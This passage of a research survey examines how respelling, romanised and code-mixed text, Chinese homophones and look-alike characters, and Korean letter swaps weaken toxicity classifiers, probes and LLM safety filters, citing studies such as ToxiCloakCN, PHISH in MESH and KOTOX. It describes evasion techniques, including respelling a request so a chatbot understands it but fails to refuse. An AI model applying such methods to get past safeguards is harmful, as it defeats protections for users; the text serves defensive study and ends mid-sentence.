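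### Small changes can also raise a score

The vocabulary gap that hides a respelled insult can also cause a false alarm when the respelled word is affectionate. Suppose the invented classifier gives "love" a weight of −2.0, and a friend's message, "Love you, you idiot", scores 0.38. If the friend writes "luv" instead, which is not in the vocabulary, the classifier doesn't apply that weight and the score rises to 0.82.

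Subword tokenisation can create false signs of toxicity as well as hide real ones. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is normally a single token. With an extra "s", "asssembly" can split into "ass" and "sembly", so a harmless typo gives the model a mildly rude word as input. The example covers only tokenisation. Whether a toxicity score would rise depends on how well the model's later layers reassemble the word.

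Perspective's early scores could be too high as well as too low. When Hosseini and colleagues negated all nine of their phrases, including the insult about climate change, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Gröndahl and colleagues added a swear word to friendly or neutral sentences, and the score for "I am so tired" rose from 6% to 85%. Some of that increase could be defended because Jigsaw's definition of toxicity includes rudeness, but the sentence didn't attack anyone. Although neither change is a respelling, both show the same dependence on single familiar words.

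*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how ordinary typing errors affect a newer type of detector, the probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal vectors of a language model, here a Llama model, and flags malicious prompts. With the threshold set so that it flagged 1% of harmless messages, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious ones. An average of 3.3 small errors per message, such as a letter from a neighbouring key or a wrong capital, cut that to 85.4%, although nobody had chosen the errors to fool the probe.

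A single mistyped letter rotated the model's internal vector at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, even when the number of tokens stayed the same. The effect faded to less than 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. This probe took its input from the very end of the message, and the researchers had placed most of the errors near there, which made the test hard. A probe that averaged over the last 16 tokens lost less than one percentage point. But when the researchers put a typo in every second word, the averaging probe lost 4.5 points because no undamaged stretch was left.

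The chance that the original probe would score a random malicious message above a random harmless one fell only slightly, from 99.8% to about 99.3%. But more malicious messages dropped below the threshold than harmless ones rose above it, and David and colleagues found that moving the threshold could not restore both error rates. The imbalance makes sense if a high score usually depends on a few strong signals, because a random typo can easily destroy one in a malicious message but seldom creates one in a harmless message.

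## Romanised and code-mixed text: misses, false alarms and human review

A program can try to correct a typo in English, but romanised words often have no correct spelling. People who type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters write down roughly what they hear, so two people can spell the same word differently without either making a mistake. This variation causes many of the same problems for filters as deliberate respelling, even when the writers aren't trying to evade anything. Filters miss abuse in these messages and also flag or hold back many harmless ones.

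### One word, many spellings

South Asian languages have no standard spelling system in common use for writing them in Latin letters, unlike Chinese, which has pinyin. *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a blog whose readers spelled the Hindi word for "corruption" as "bhrashtachar", "bhrastachar", "bharastachar" and "barashtachaar" in a single comment thread. The Urdu word for "what" can appear as "kia", "kya" or "keeya", according to *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025).

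To collect such variants, Roark and colleagues showed native speakers of twelve languages thousands of words in the usual script and asked them to write each one in Latin letters, then to add any other spellings they could think of. They collected an average of 1.8 spellings per word for Hindi, 2.7 for Tamil, 3.8 for Bengali and 4.2 for Urdu. These figures are a rough guide, because some annotators offered more alternatives than others and the words came from Wikipedia rather than from chat. Many of the words were English loanwords, such as "temple", for which people mostly gave the English spelling.

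Romanised spellings vary because they follow speech, which differs by region, and because writers have different habits. Someone writing the Hindi word for "corruption" can choose between "bhr" and "bhar", between "s" and "sh", and between "char" and "chaar". These choices alone allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 spellings. A word list has to include all eight to match the word reliably, and a subword tokeniser may split each of them differently.

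People also shorten words. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages to a maternal health organisation in India. One writer typed "krna" for "karna" (to do) and "ni" for "nahi" (not). Short romanised words are often spelled the same as English ones. In Hindi, "main" means "I", "me" means "in" and "par" means "but". In one message, which contains "main", "par" and the English words "7 months pregnant", the writer says she can't feel her baby move. The language model took it for a question about a seven-month-old baby who wasn't moving. We can't tell which words misled the model, but a reader who took "main" and "par" for English would be unable to follow the grammar of the sentence.

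Romanised languages can also resemble one another. Hindi and Urdu are written in different scripts but share much of their everyday vocabulary, so they may be hard for a program to tell apart in Latin letters. A system that identifies the language of a message before choosing a classifier may therefore choose the wrong one.

### Common in messages, scarce in data

Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Invisible Gap* that hundreds of millions of Indians write their languages in Roman letters, as in the Hindi "aap kaise hain" ("how are you"). In Khullar and colleagues' sample, romanised messages made up more than 80% of the Hindi and 73% of the Telugu, but less than half of the Kannada, Marathi and Nepali. Yet three well-known multilingual test sets that Sharma and colleagues checked contain no romanised text.

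Training data is scarce partly because most romanised writing is private conversation. Collecting romanised Hindi from the web requires a program that recognises it, and that program must itself be trained on romanised Hindi. Hussain, Qasim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with QLoRA for Offensive Language Detection*, gathered 46,026 comments in mixed English and romanised Urdu. But they knew of no language models pretrained on romanised Urdu, so they ran the comments through Google's translator and trained their classifiers on the English output. Their best model reached an F1 score of 0.91, which, as they acknowledge, measures how well it classifies translations. According to *Think Outside the Data* (2025), more data would not solve everything, because developers design most language models, and the programs that prepare text for them, with English in mind.

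Commercial filters cover little of this writing. Perspective API's *How it Works* lists Hinglish but no other code-mixed variety, and it does not list Tamil, Bengali or Urdu in any script.

A good score on one kind of text doesn't guarantee a good score on another. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, reports that a model built on English scored 96.2% on code-mixed text after further training but only 73.6% on text in native scripts. The English words in code-mixed messages may be enough for an English-based model to make the right decision. A multilingual model in the same benchmark had its lowest score, 73%, on Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. Arabizi writers use digits for sounds that Latin letters don't represent well, as in "mar7aba" for "marhaba" (hello). A filter that treats a digit inside a word as a sign of evasion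 would flag a lot of ordinary Arabizi.

### Abuse that an English tool misses

In *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection*, Chebolu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran three existing kinds of tool on two collections of Hinglish posts: Detoxify, an English toxicity classifier; a classifier trained on abuse in Indian languages; and a fixed list of slurs, threats and similar patterns.

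| Tool | Abusive posts with English profanity that it caught | Abusive posts with romanised slurs that it caught | Harmless slang or quoted abuse that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 98.5% | 6.7% | 62.8% |
| Classifier for Indian languages | 48.8% | 12.6% | 44.7% |
| Word and pattern list | 5.6% | 54.4% | 5.5% |

Detoxify missed 93% of the posts with romanised slurs, as one would expect of a model that learned its toxic words from English. The simple list did far better because it included romanised slurs, but it still missed almost half of the posts. Even this result may overstate how well the list works. The list also caught every violent threat in the collections, which suggests that the researchers used similar patterns to sort the posts into groups.

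The last column covers only 199 posts, all awkward cases, so it overstates how often Detoxify would flag harmless posts in general. Still, Detoxify missed nearly all the romanised slurs and flagged most of the friendly or quoted English swearing.

Chebolu and colleagues then trained a model to weight each tool according to the text. This raised the F1 score for posts with explicit slurs from 0.680 to 0.739. For romanised Hindi, the score was 0.768 with the tools and 0.770 without them, because better weighting could not supply information that all the tools lacked.

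### Five language models and 53 Bangla insults

Large language models can usually tell what a romanised insult means. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 53 derogatory terms in Bangla (Bengali). The models were mostly small, cheap versions, such as GPT-4o-mini. In each prompt, a 21-year-old student named Rahim asked the meaning of a term someone had called him.

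The researchers wrote the prompt in Bangla script, then romanised all of it. In a further test, they put spaces between the characters of the insult. They also asked about matching English terms. Annotators recorded whether each answer explained the term correctly and whether it repeated the term. Each row of the table covers 265 answers.

| Prompt | Explained the term correctly | Repeated the term |
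|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 89.06% | 92.83% |
| Romanised Bangla | 83.77% | 95.47% |
| Bangla with added spaces | 76.23% | 68.68% |
| English | 96.98% | 92.83% |
| English with added spaces | 87.55% | 45.28% |

The five models together gave 14 fewer correct answers out of 265 when the terms were romanised, although one model improved. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b interpreted 79% of the terms correctly in Bangla script and 96% in Latin letters, which Habib and colleagues attribute to the large share of Latin-script text in its training data. The other four models together fell from about 92% to 81%.

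Habib and colleagues count every repetition as a failure of "containment", meaning that the model's safety training did not hold back an offensive word. With this prompt, repetition is a weak measure of harm, because the student has already typed the word and an explanation normally repeats it. The models repeated the English terms just as often as the Bangla ones, although their safety training is presumably strongest in English. A model that refused to answer would do better on this measure but would not explain the word to the student. A test of harm would have to check whether a model produces abuse aimed at somebody.

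When the researchers added spaces to the Bangla terms, repetition fell to 68.68%. They attributed the drop to the models failing to read the terms, rather than to caution. The spaces break a term into unfamiliar tokens, and the models gave confused or nonsensical answers that stopped before naming it. Every model had understood one insult in romanised form, but none did once it contained spaces.

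The models' failure to read some terms can't be the whole explanation, however. In English, they still explained 88% of the spaced-out terms correctly but repeated only 45% of them. Perhaps they explained some terms without writing them out, or the annotators didn't count copies that still had spaces. Whatever the cause, the lower figure is not evidence that the models became more careful.

In another part of the audit, the models rated how offensive 100 Bangla terms were, from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of five native speakers. The models' ratings averaged 3.88, while the speakers' averaged 2.99. The models gave an average of 4.5 to a phrase meaning "go trip and fall", which the speakers had rated 1, but only 3 to a graphic threat that the speakers had rated 5. A filter that relied on such ratings would overrate mild slang and underrate some of the worst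 messages, even when it could read both.

### The same message in English and in Tamil-English

In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) tested whether a moderation system takes the same action on a message when only the wording changes. They took English messages from HateBenchSet, which people had labelled as hateful or not hateful, and used a program to rewrite them in a mixture of English and romanised Tamil. After discarding about a quarter of the results, they had 3,017 test messages, each in matching versions.

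The detector was mBERT, which the researchers trained only on the English messages. The system allowed messages that scored below 0.031, flagged those that scored above 0.80, and sent the rest to a human reviewer. The researchers chose these thresholds on 738 other English messages, picking the pair that sent the fewest messages to review while allowing at most 5% of hateful messages and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. They kept the same thresholds for the mixed versions.

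The system made a different decision on 26.5% of the messages once they were in mixed language:

| | English | Tamil-English |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all messages sent to review | 0.138 | 0.297 |
| Share of harmless messages flagged | 0.069 | 0.104 |
| Share of hateful messages allowed | 0.040 | 0.011 |

Mixing languages hid hate from Detoxify. In this system, it reduced the number of hateful messages allowed automatically, but it increased the number of harmless messages flagged and more than doubled the number of messages sent to review.

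The thresholds account for part of the difference. A message had to score almost zero to be allowed. If the Tamil words raised a hateful message's score from 0.02 to 0.05, the message moved from "allow" to "review", whereas a filter with a single threshold of 0.5 would have allowed both versions. Of the hateful messages allowed in English, 79% went to review in the mixed version and 12% were flagged. Reviewers may still allow the messages sent to them.

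The examples in the study suggest another possible reason. The system allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" but flagged "Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous", in which "oru" is Tamil for "a". The rewriting kept the group's name in English but disrupted the sentence around it, so a detector that has learned to associate such names with hate has less evidence that the message is harmless. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it would fit their result for messages entirely in Tamil. The system sent 64% of those messages to review and flagged only 6.0% of the harmless ones, a smaller share than in the mixed version.

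The size of the effect depends heavily on the detector. With MetaHateBERT, a hate-speech model used without further training, the share of harmless messages flagged rose from 0.029 in English to 0.436 in Tamil-English. Again, the share of hateful messages allowed through fell, from 0.045 to 0.014. A third model, HateBERT, sent every message to review in both forms, so its results can't be used to measure the effect of mixing.

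All the mixed messages were machine-generated, and the researchers caution that they may not resemble real traffic. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) supports this concern. People mostly write mixed Hindi and English in Latin letters, but models often include Hindi script, and native speakers found some of the Bengali-English output bookish. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues removed rewrites that were malformed or had changed the meaning, and this may also have removed the noisiest text, which could be the hardest for a filter.

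### Sending disagreements to a person

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no further training. The system scores two versions of each message, in this study the English original and the mixed rewrite. If both scores lead to the same action, the system takes it; otherwise, a human reviews the message.

The rule can't cause more automatic errors than either version would alone, because the system flags a harmless message only if it would have flagged both versions. On the mixed messages, the share of harmless messages flagged fell from 0.104 to 0.046, and the share of hateful messages allowed fell from 0.011 to 0.003, but the review rate rose from 0.297 to 0.355. A rule that instead sends a message to review whenever the detector is less than 96.5% confident flagged fewer harmless messages (0.032), but it allowed more hateful ones (0.016) and sent more messages to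 review (0.417).

These rates look small until one applies them to a busy site. Suppose it receives 99,000 harmless messages:

| | English | Tamil-English | Tamil-English with the disagreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 6,800 | about 10,300 | about 4,600 |
| Sent to review | about 16,000 | about 39,000 | about 45,000 |

The first row multiplies 99,000 by the false-flag rates. The second is an estimate, because the study gives review rates only for hateful and harmless messages combined. But it also reports how often harmless messages moved from one action to another, which implies that about 16% of them went to review in English and about 40% in Tamil-English. The 40% is higher than the overall rate of 0.297 because roughly half of the test messages were hateful, and the system flagged most of those without review. These rates come from one dataset and one detector, so they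 could be very different on another site.

The experiment left out some of the work that the disagreement rule requires. It used the existing English original of every mixed message, but a real site has only what the user typed. The site would have to produce the second version by translating the message or transliterating it back into native script, which takes time and computing power and introduces errors. Bad translations would create more disagreements and send more messages to review. A site that did have a faithful English version of every message could score that version alone and review 13.8% of messages instead of 35.5%, if it could accept the higher error rates.

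Human review is also less reliable than the rule assumes. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) report that moderators are often overworked and underpaid, and that companies commonly have them judge dialects other than their own, which leads to many errors. A reviewer from one country may have to handle posts from across a region. If such reviewers also had to judge thousands of code-mixed messages, their mistakes could replace the filter's.

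### Understanding a message and still misjudging it

A wrong decision on a romanised message can mean that the model misread it, or that it read the message correctly and judged it badly. The health study by Khullar and colleagues helps to separate these. They asked language models to sort 3,153 real messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to tell. Averaged over four of the best models, the errors shifted as follows:

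| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Emergency | Insufficient information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |

This resembles the Tamil-English result. On romanised text, the models labelled fewer emergencies as routine, but they raised more false alarms and used the undecided label much more often. They labelled 65.4% of emergencies correctly in romanised text, close to the 66.8% in native script.

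People who romanise may ask about different things, which could distort the comparison. To hold the content constant, the researchers had GPT-4o translate 453 health prompts, already labelled by doctors, into six languages, in both native and romanised script. The models' F1 scores were still 5.4 points lower on average for the romanised versions.

Next they looked at the written reasoning of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A second model judged whether that reasoning captured what the patient had said, regardless of the final label. Where both versions of a prompt passed this check, the F1 score was 74.8 for native script and 70.9 for romanised text. English scored 74.7, about the same as native script, so only the script still made a difference. With romanised text, the score fell by 11.2 points in Kannada and 8.9 in Marathi but rose slightly in Punjabi.

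One romanised Hindi message came from someone with a fever and stomach pain three days after colon surgery. The model's reasoning included all of these facts and listed infection and internal bleeding as possible causes, but it then cited a lack of detail and classified the case as only conditionally urgent. The model correctly classified the same message as an emergency when it was written in Hindi script.

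The check on understanding passed reasoning with slight distortions as long as the main clinical facts were right, and it agreed with human judges about 86% of the time, so small misreadings may explain some of the remaining gap. Misreading was the bigger problem in Telugu and Kannada. Among the errors on real romanised messages, the model had understood the writer in only 26% of the Telugu cases and 19% of the Kannada cases, compared with 73% of the Hindi cases.

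These were health questions, and nobody in the study was trying to get past a filter. But someone who deliberately respells a Hindi-English request by sound needs this kind of gap between understanding and deciding, because they want a chatbot to understand the request and fail to refuse it. Because of this gap, a developer also can't show that a filter handles romanised text just by asking the underlying model to translate some.

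Khullar and colleagues reduced the gap by giving a second pass only to messages left undecided after the first. In the second pass, the model rewrote each message in native script and then reasoned step by step. For GPT-4o, this raised the F1 score on romanised messages from 75.9 to 82.5 and the share of emergencies caught from 64.3% to 69.3%. Only about a quarter of all messages needed the second pass, and applying it to every message cut the share of emergencies caught to 51.7%. A moderation system could do the same before sending undecided messages to a person, though the study provides no evidence of how well this would work for abuse.

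### What ordinary writers lose

People mostly romanise for convenience. Bhatia and Elswah (2025) surveyed 147 frequent social media users in India and Sri Lanka for *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, and interviewed 17 people, including creators and moderators. Interviewees said that devices with Latin keyboards are everywhere, while Tamil keyboards are hard to find or use. Typical examples of romanised Tamil are "super-a-irukku" ("it's great") and "konjam matter iruku" ("there's a bit of a problem").

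Some Tamil speakers romanise, mix languages and spell freely to evade moderation. One interviewee described people who replace the everyday word for "dog" with the classical one, or switch its letters around, so that readers will understand the insult but the algorithm won't detect it. Others add asterisks. Because ordinary writers also romanise, mix languages and spell freely, none of these habits is good evidence of intent on its own.

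Users told Bhatia and Elswah that their feeds were full of abuse in Tamil, and also that platforms unfairly removed Tamil posts. These are users' impressions of systems that platforms largely keep secret, and many of the suspected removals concerned politics rather than spelling. But both complaints could be true, because a filter can miss a romanised slur it has never learned and also flag a harmless sentence in which it recognises only the name of a group. Poor coverage occasionally helps users. Elswah and colleagues found that some Quechua speakers posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because moderators often left it alone. The lack of moderation also leaves them less protected from abuse in Quechua.

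Human review is a burden even when the reviewer decides correctly, because the message may stay hidden until then, and a reply in a live chat is of little use an hour later. If the estimates from the Tamil-English study held on a real site, about 40% of harmless code-mixed messages would wait for a reviewer, compared with 16% of harmless English ones. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues warn that extra review could mainly affect communities that mix languages often, although they did not measure the effect on particular groups.

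A site could overlook this if it measured only its overall false-flag rate. If one in ten of its harmless messages were code-mixed and it used MetaHateBERT with the rates from the study, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 2.9% + 0.1 × 43.6%, or about 7%, which is nearly the same as mBERT's rate on plain English. The site would still flag almost 44% of the harmless code-mixed messages its users post.

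## Sound-based substitution in Chinese and Korean

Besides spelling words by sound in Latin letters, Chinese and Korean speakers can respell them by sound in their own script, because each script has several ways to write the same syllable or a very similar one. The two scripts work differently, so a filter needs different information for each to detect the respelled words.

### What each script allows

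A Chinese character normally stands for one syllable, and Mandarin has far more characters than syllables, so many characters share a sound. The sentence "我不李姐" literally reads "I don't Miss Li", but a reader who sounds it out recognises "我不理解" ("I don't understand"), because 李姐 and 理解 both sound like "lǐjiě". Every character is ordinary, so nothing looks misspelled.

*Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) divides these substitutions into four kinds. A Hanzi replacement swaps one Chinese character (Hanzi) for another, as in the joke about Miss Li. An alphabet replacement uses Latin letters, usually from pinyin, the official romanisation of Mandarin, written in full or as initials, but sometimes from an English word, such as "eye" for 爱 (ài, "love"). A numerical replacement uses digits for their sound, as in "88" (bābā) for "bye-bye" (bàibài). A mixed replacement combines at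 least two of these, as in "1个鸡会", where a digit replaces the word for "one" and the character for "chicken" replaces half of the word for "chance".

The sounds need not match exactly. A writer may choose a character with a different tone, or swap "n" for "l", two sounds that speakers of some dialects don't distinguish. According to Guo and colleagues, such near matches are far more common than exact ones.

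Hangul, the Korean alphabet, groups its letters into square blocks, one per syllable. Each block has an initial consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. For example, 김 ("kim") consists of ㄱ (k), ㅣ (i) and ㅁ (m). A writer can change one letter in a block without changing the rest. Many consonants sound similar, such as plain ㄱ and breathy ㅋ, as do many vowels, so 한국인 ("Korean person") can become 헌쿡인. Some consonants that sound different at the start of a syllable sound the same at the end, which is why 낫 ("sickle"), 낮 ("daytime") and 낯 ("face") are all pronounced "nat". A final consonant can also carry over to the next syllable in speech, so 하라버지 spells 할아버지 ("grandfather") exactly as it sounds.

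Hangul has 19 initial consonants, 21 vowels and 28 options for the final position (27 consonants or none), which allows 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 syllable blocks. Ordinary text uses only a fraction of them, so a respelled Korean word may contain a block that was absent from a tokeniser's training data, whereas a respelled Chinese word more often consists of familiar characters that are wrong for that word.

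### Artificial homophones in Chinese

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCloakCN*, measured how much homophones damage detection by testing models on the same sentences before and after alteration. They took 4,582 sentences from an existing collection of Chinese posts, half of them offensive, and had a program replace 30% of the characters in each with homophones. They made another version with emoji. Four of the detectors had been trained on COLD, a different collection of Chinese posts, and GPT-4o had no special training. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless sentences, with instructions in Chinese for the language models:

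| Detector | Original | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector (based on BERT) | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

Homophones lowered the detectors' scores by 0.02 to 0.07. GPT-4o's score fell the most but was still the highest. Xiao and colleagues also report that a word list's score fell from 0.300 to 0.003. The list probably did stop matching, but the figure of 0.003 must come from some measure other than macro F1. A list that matched nothing would label every sentence harmless, which gives a macro F1 of 0.33 on a balanced test.

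Converting text to pinyin without tones undoes exact homophone substitutions, since both versions have the same transcription, but it also removes the distinction between different words that sound alike. When Xiao and colleagues gave the three smaller language models only pinyin, each model scored the same on the original and altered sentences. Those scores (0.61 to 0.63) were lower than the models' scores on altered characters.

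Giving the smaller models both characters and pinyin didn't help them either, and their scores on altered text fell by 0.02 to 0.03. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.727 to 0.741, although Xiao and colleagues conclude that adding pinyin made every model worse. That gain may be noise, because on pinyin alone GPT-4o scored 0.741 for the original sentences and 0.723 for the altered ones, even though the input should have been the same both times.

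### Real posts from RedNote

Guo and colleagues object that a program makes simpler and more predictable substitutions than people do. Their dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, contains 500 real comments from RedNote, a large Chinese social media platform. Every comment contains a sound-based substitution, but only 250 are offensive. The harmless ones are mostly wordplay and typing errors, so a filter can't do well by flagging every odd spelling.

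They tested seven language models from 2024 and early 2025. The best F1 score for offensive posts was 0.672, from OpenAI's o3-mini, which missed 46% of them. The other models missed between 42% and 58%. False flags were less common, ranging from 2% of harmless posts for GPT-4o to 15% for the largest Qwen model. For two of the models, Guo and colleagues also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and adding toneless pinyin:

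| Prompt | GPT-4o: missed | GPT-4o: falsely flagged | Qwen2.5-32B: missed | Qwen2.5-32B: falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 56.4% | 2.4% | 47.6% | 14.8% |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 62.8% | 2.4% | 59.6% | 8.0% |
| Verdict only, with pinyin | 50.0% | 3.6% | 42.0% | 15.6% |

Reasoning made the models miss more toxic text. Guo and colleagues analyse an insult that reads on the surface as a remark about a building sheltered from the wind. Both models generated explanations of why a remark about a building is harmless. GPT-4o's included a statement that it had found no offensive homophones, while Qwen's did not mention sound. For Qwen, reasoning also reduced false flags, so part of the effect was that the model flagged less text overall.

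Pinyin is easy to add and helped both models a little. With it, GPT-4o caught 16 more of the 250 offensive posts and made three more false flags. Guo and colleagues say that this recovers much of the lost accuracy, but they have no plainly spelled versions of the posts, so nobody knows how much accuracy was lost. GPT-4o also did slightly better with pinyin in the earlier study, and the models that got worse there were small. It was the only model in both studies, so the two disagree less than Guo and colleagues suggest when they present their result as a correction. Another method for Chinese, C2TU, uses a graph of homophones to restore the original characters before classification.

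The hardest posts were those that replaced one Chinese character with another. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.574 on these, compared with 0.891 on Latin letters, 0.741 on digits and 0.875 on mixed replacements. The last two scores are rough, since only 13 of the digit posts and 18 of the mixed ones were offensive. An ordinary character doesn't stand out in a Chinese word the way a digit or Latin letter does, though Guo and colleagues call mixed replacement the most sophisticated strategy. Firoozfar and colleagues similarly found that models often missed ordinary English words that sounded like the intended one.

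GPT-4o's score of 0.597 on real posts covers only the offensive class, so it isn't directly comparable with its 0.727 on artificial homophones. Its macro F1 on real posts, calculated from the published error counts, is 0.68. The remaining gap could easily come from different posts and prompts, so these scores don't show that real substitutions are much harder.

There are still good reasons to expect a difference. The program in ToxiCloakCN altered whichever words its dictionary covered, so it could change a harmless word and leave the insult in plain spelling, which someone trying to evade a filter would not do. People also use near-homophones, which a dictionary of exact homophones won't contain. A proper test would run the models on the real posts and on copies that people had restored to standard spelling.

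### Characters altered by shape

Chinese writers can also replace a character with others that look like it. For example, they can split 加 (jiā, "add") into its two parts and type 力口, or use the Japanese letters カロ, which look much the same. People still see 加, but a pinyin converter would turn 力口 into "li kou", so pronunciation doesn't help to recover the original character.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on such changes, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The researchers compared each altered text with its original under the same model, prompt and input format, so a different mix of posts can't explain any difference in results. They also marked the words that decide each label, such as an insult or the name of a group, and altered only those words, only the rest of the text, or both. Two annotators who saw the altered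 characters one at a time, without context, identified 99% correctly.

The models had to choose among four labels: hostile to a group, otherwise abusive, benign, or unclear without context. Across 176,916 comparisons, accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points. The miss rate for harmful text rose by 6.1 points and the false-flag rate by 4.7. Altering only the decisive words lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, altering only the other words lowered it by 2.1, and altering both lowered it by 8.5.

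Wang and colleagues emphasise that the models kept only 75.7% of the verdicts they had originally got right. That sounds worse than a five-point loss in accuracy because it leaves out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. The models were right on about half of the original texts, so losing 24.3% of those verdicts means that about 12 in every 100 texts went from right to wrong, and about 7 in 100 must have gone from wrong to right. Altered characters made the verdicts less stable as well as less accurate. The annotators also often disagreed about the labels before they reconciled their decisions.

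Wang and colleagues then tried warning the models that the text might be disguised, and showing them the text as an image. The table gives the share of originally correct verdicts that survived, averaged over the models, on a smaller set of 157 texts:

| Input | Characters split into parts | Look-alikes from another script |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Text, with warning | 84.6% | 77.6% |
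| Image | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Image, with warning | 79.6% | 81.7% |

The warning helped by only one or two points on average. Images helped with look-alikes, which keep the appearance of the original, but made split characters harder. The image rows cover ten models because the two from DeepSeek took only text, but leaving DeepSeek out of the text rows does not change the pattern.

The choice of model mattered much more than either measure. When both the decisive words and the rest contained split characters, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept 98% of its correct verdicts and Intern-S1-Pro kept 52%. Some gains from the warning were larger than the averages. With look-alikes throughout the text, it raised GPT-5.5's score from 66.7% to 76.8%.

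This evidence does not establish whether sound-based or shape-based substitution hides toxic text better. Wang and colleagues did not test sound-based changes separately, and some of their original texts came from PCR-ToxiCN and already contained such changes. ToxiCloakCN used older models and a different score. The two kinds of substitution do need different defences, since pinyin can help only with homophones and images only with look-alikes.

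### Near-sounding letters in Korean

*PHISH in MESH* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack and a defence for Korean. The attack, PHISH, replaces one or two letters in a syllable block with similar-sounding Korean letters. The researchers applied it to 10%, 20% or 30% of the syllables that can be changed this way.

They trained three detectors based on Korean language models, using only unaltered comments, and then tested them. The detectors failed partly because their vocabularies lacked the altered syllable blocks. With one letter changed in 30% of the eligible syllables, unknown tokens rose from 0.4% to 17.9% of the input for KLUE-BERT, but only from 0.5% to 4.7% for KcBERT, which was pretrained on news comments that may already have contained many respelled words.

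The defence, MESH, gives the detector the sound of the text as a second input. A separate program converts the text into a sequence of phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish words. In an ordinary transformer, each token collects information from the other tokens through self-attention. MESH adds a step in which each token also collects information from the phoneme sequence, with more weight on the phonemes that seem most relevant to it. If the tokeniser has reduced a block to "unknown", the phonemes can still give the detector some information about the word. Kim and colleagues also tried replacing self-attention with this new step.

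The table gives F1 scores on KoLD, a collection of Korean comments, for the version that keeps self-attention. In the altered text, 30% of the eligible syllables have two letters changed.

| Detector | Clean | Altered | Clean, with MESH | Altered, with MESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLUE-BERT | 75.1 | 56.6 | 79.5 | 70.9 |
| KLUE-RoBERTa | 72.6 | 41.6 | 75.9 | 69.3 |
| KcBERT | 77.5 | 69.2 | 81.4 | 72.7 |

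MESH substantially improved the two weaker detectors' performance on altered text without training them on any. KcBERT's score rose by about the same amount on clean and altered text, so it got better overall but no more robust. A developer might get much of the benefit by starting from a model trained on enough informal writing.

The replacement version of MESH did less well. On the second collection, with one changed letter per syllable, KcBERT scored slightly lower with it than without it at all three levels of alteration, although Kim and colleagues say that both versions consistently beat the ordinary detectors on altered text.

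Kim and colleagues take the improvement on clean text as evidence that real comments already contain sound-based substitutions. That is plausible, but the version that improved most also has extra layers, and the larger size alone may explain the gain. They could have tested this by adding the same layers without phonemes. They also assumed without testing that readers can understand the altered text, although changing two letters in a three-letter block leaves little of the original.

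### KOTOX: five kinds of alteration and three tasks

Korean writers don't restrict themselves to sound. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, studied disguised reviews on travel and map sites, including Agoda and Google Maps. One of their sample phrases means roughly "that only Koreans can make out", with several consonants changed so that it fits its own description. From such reviews they derived 17 rules in five classes:

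| Class | What changes | English analogue | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonological | Letters, to others that sound similar | "krazy kat" | 27% |
| Iconological | Letters, to symbols that look similar | "sp33ch" | 29% |
| Transliteration | Script or language | "see you mañana" | 29% |
| Syntactic | Spacing and the order of syllables | "fnuny sentnece" | 35% |
| Pragmatic | Nothing in the words, but symbols surround them | hearts and brackets around a word | 36% |

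The last column gives the error rate of HateBERT, a hate-speech model, after training on altered text. Sound-based changes caused the fewest errors, although each sentence was altered by two to four rules, so the effects of the classes are not fully separate. In the Chinese study, by contrast, replacing a character with a similar-sounding one was the hardest change to detect. The Korean changes may be easier to detect because swapping a letter leaves most of the syllable block in place and often produces a non-word. The difference may also reflect training, since HateBERT was trained on text altered by these rules, while the models in the Chinese study had no such training.

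The dataset, KOTOX, contains 2,294 pairs of a neutral sentence and a toxic version of it, each altered in three ways. Its first task is to classify text as toxic or not. F1 scores for three classifiers, on clean and altered text, were as follows:

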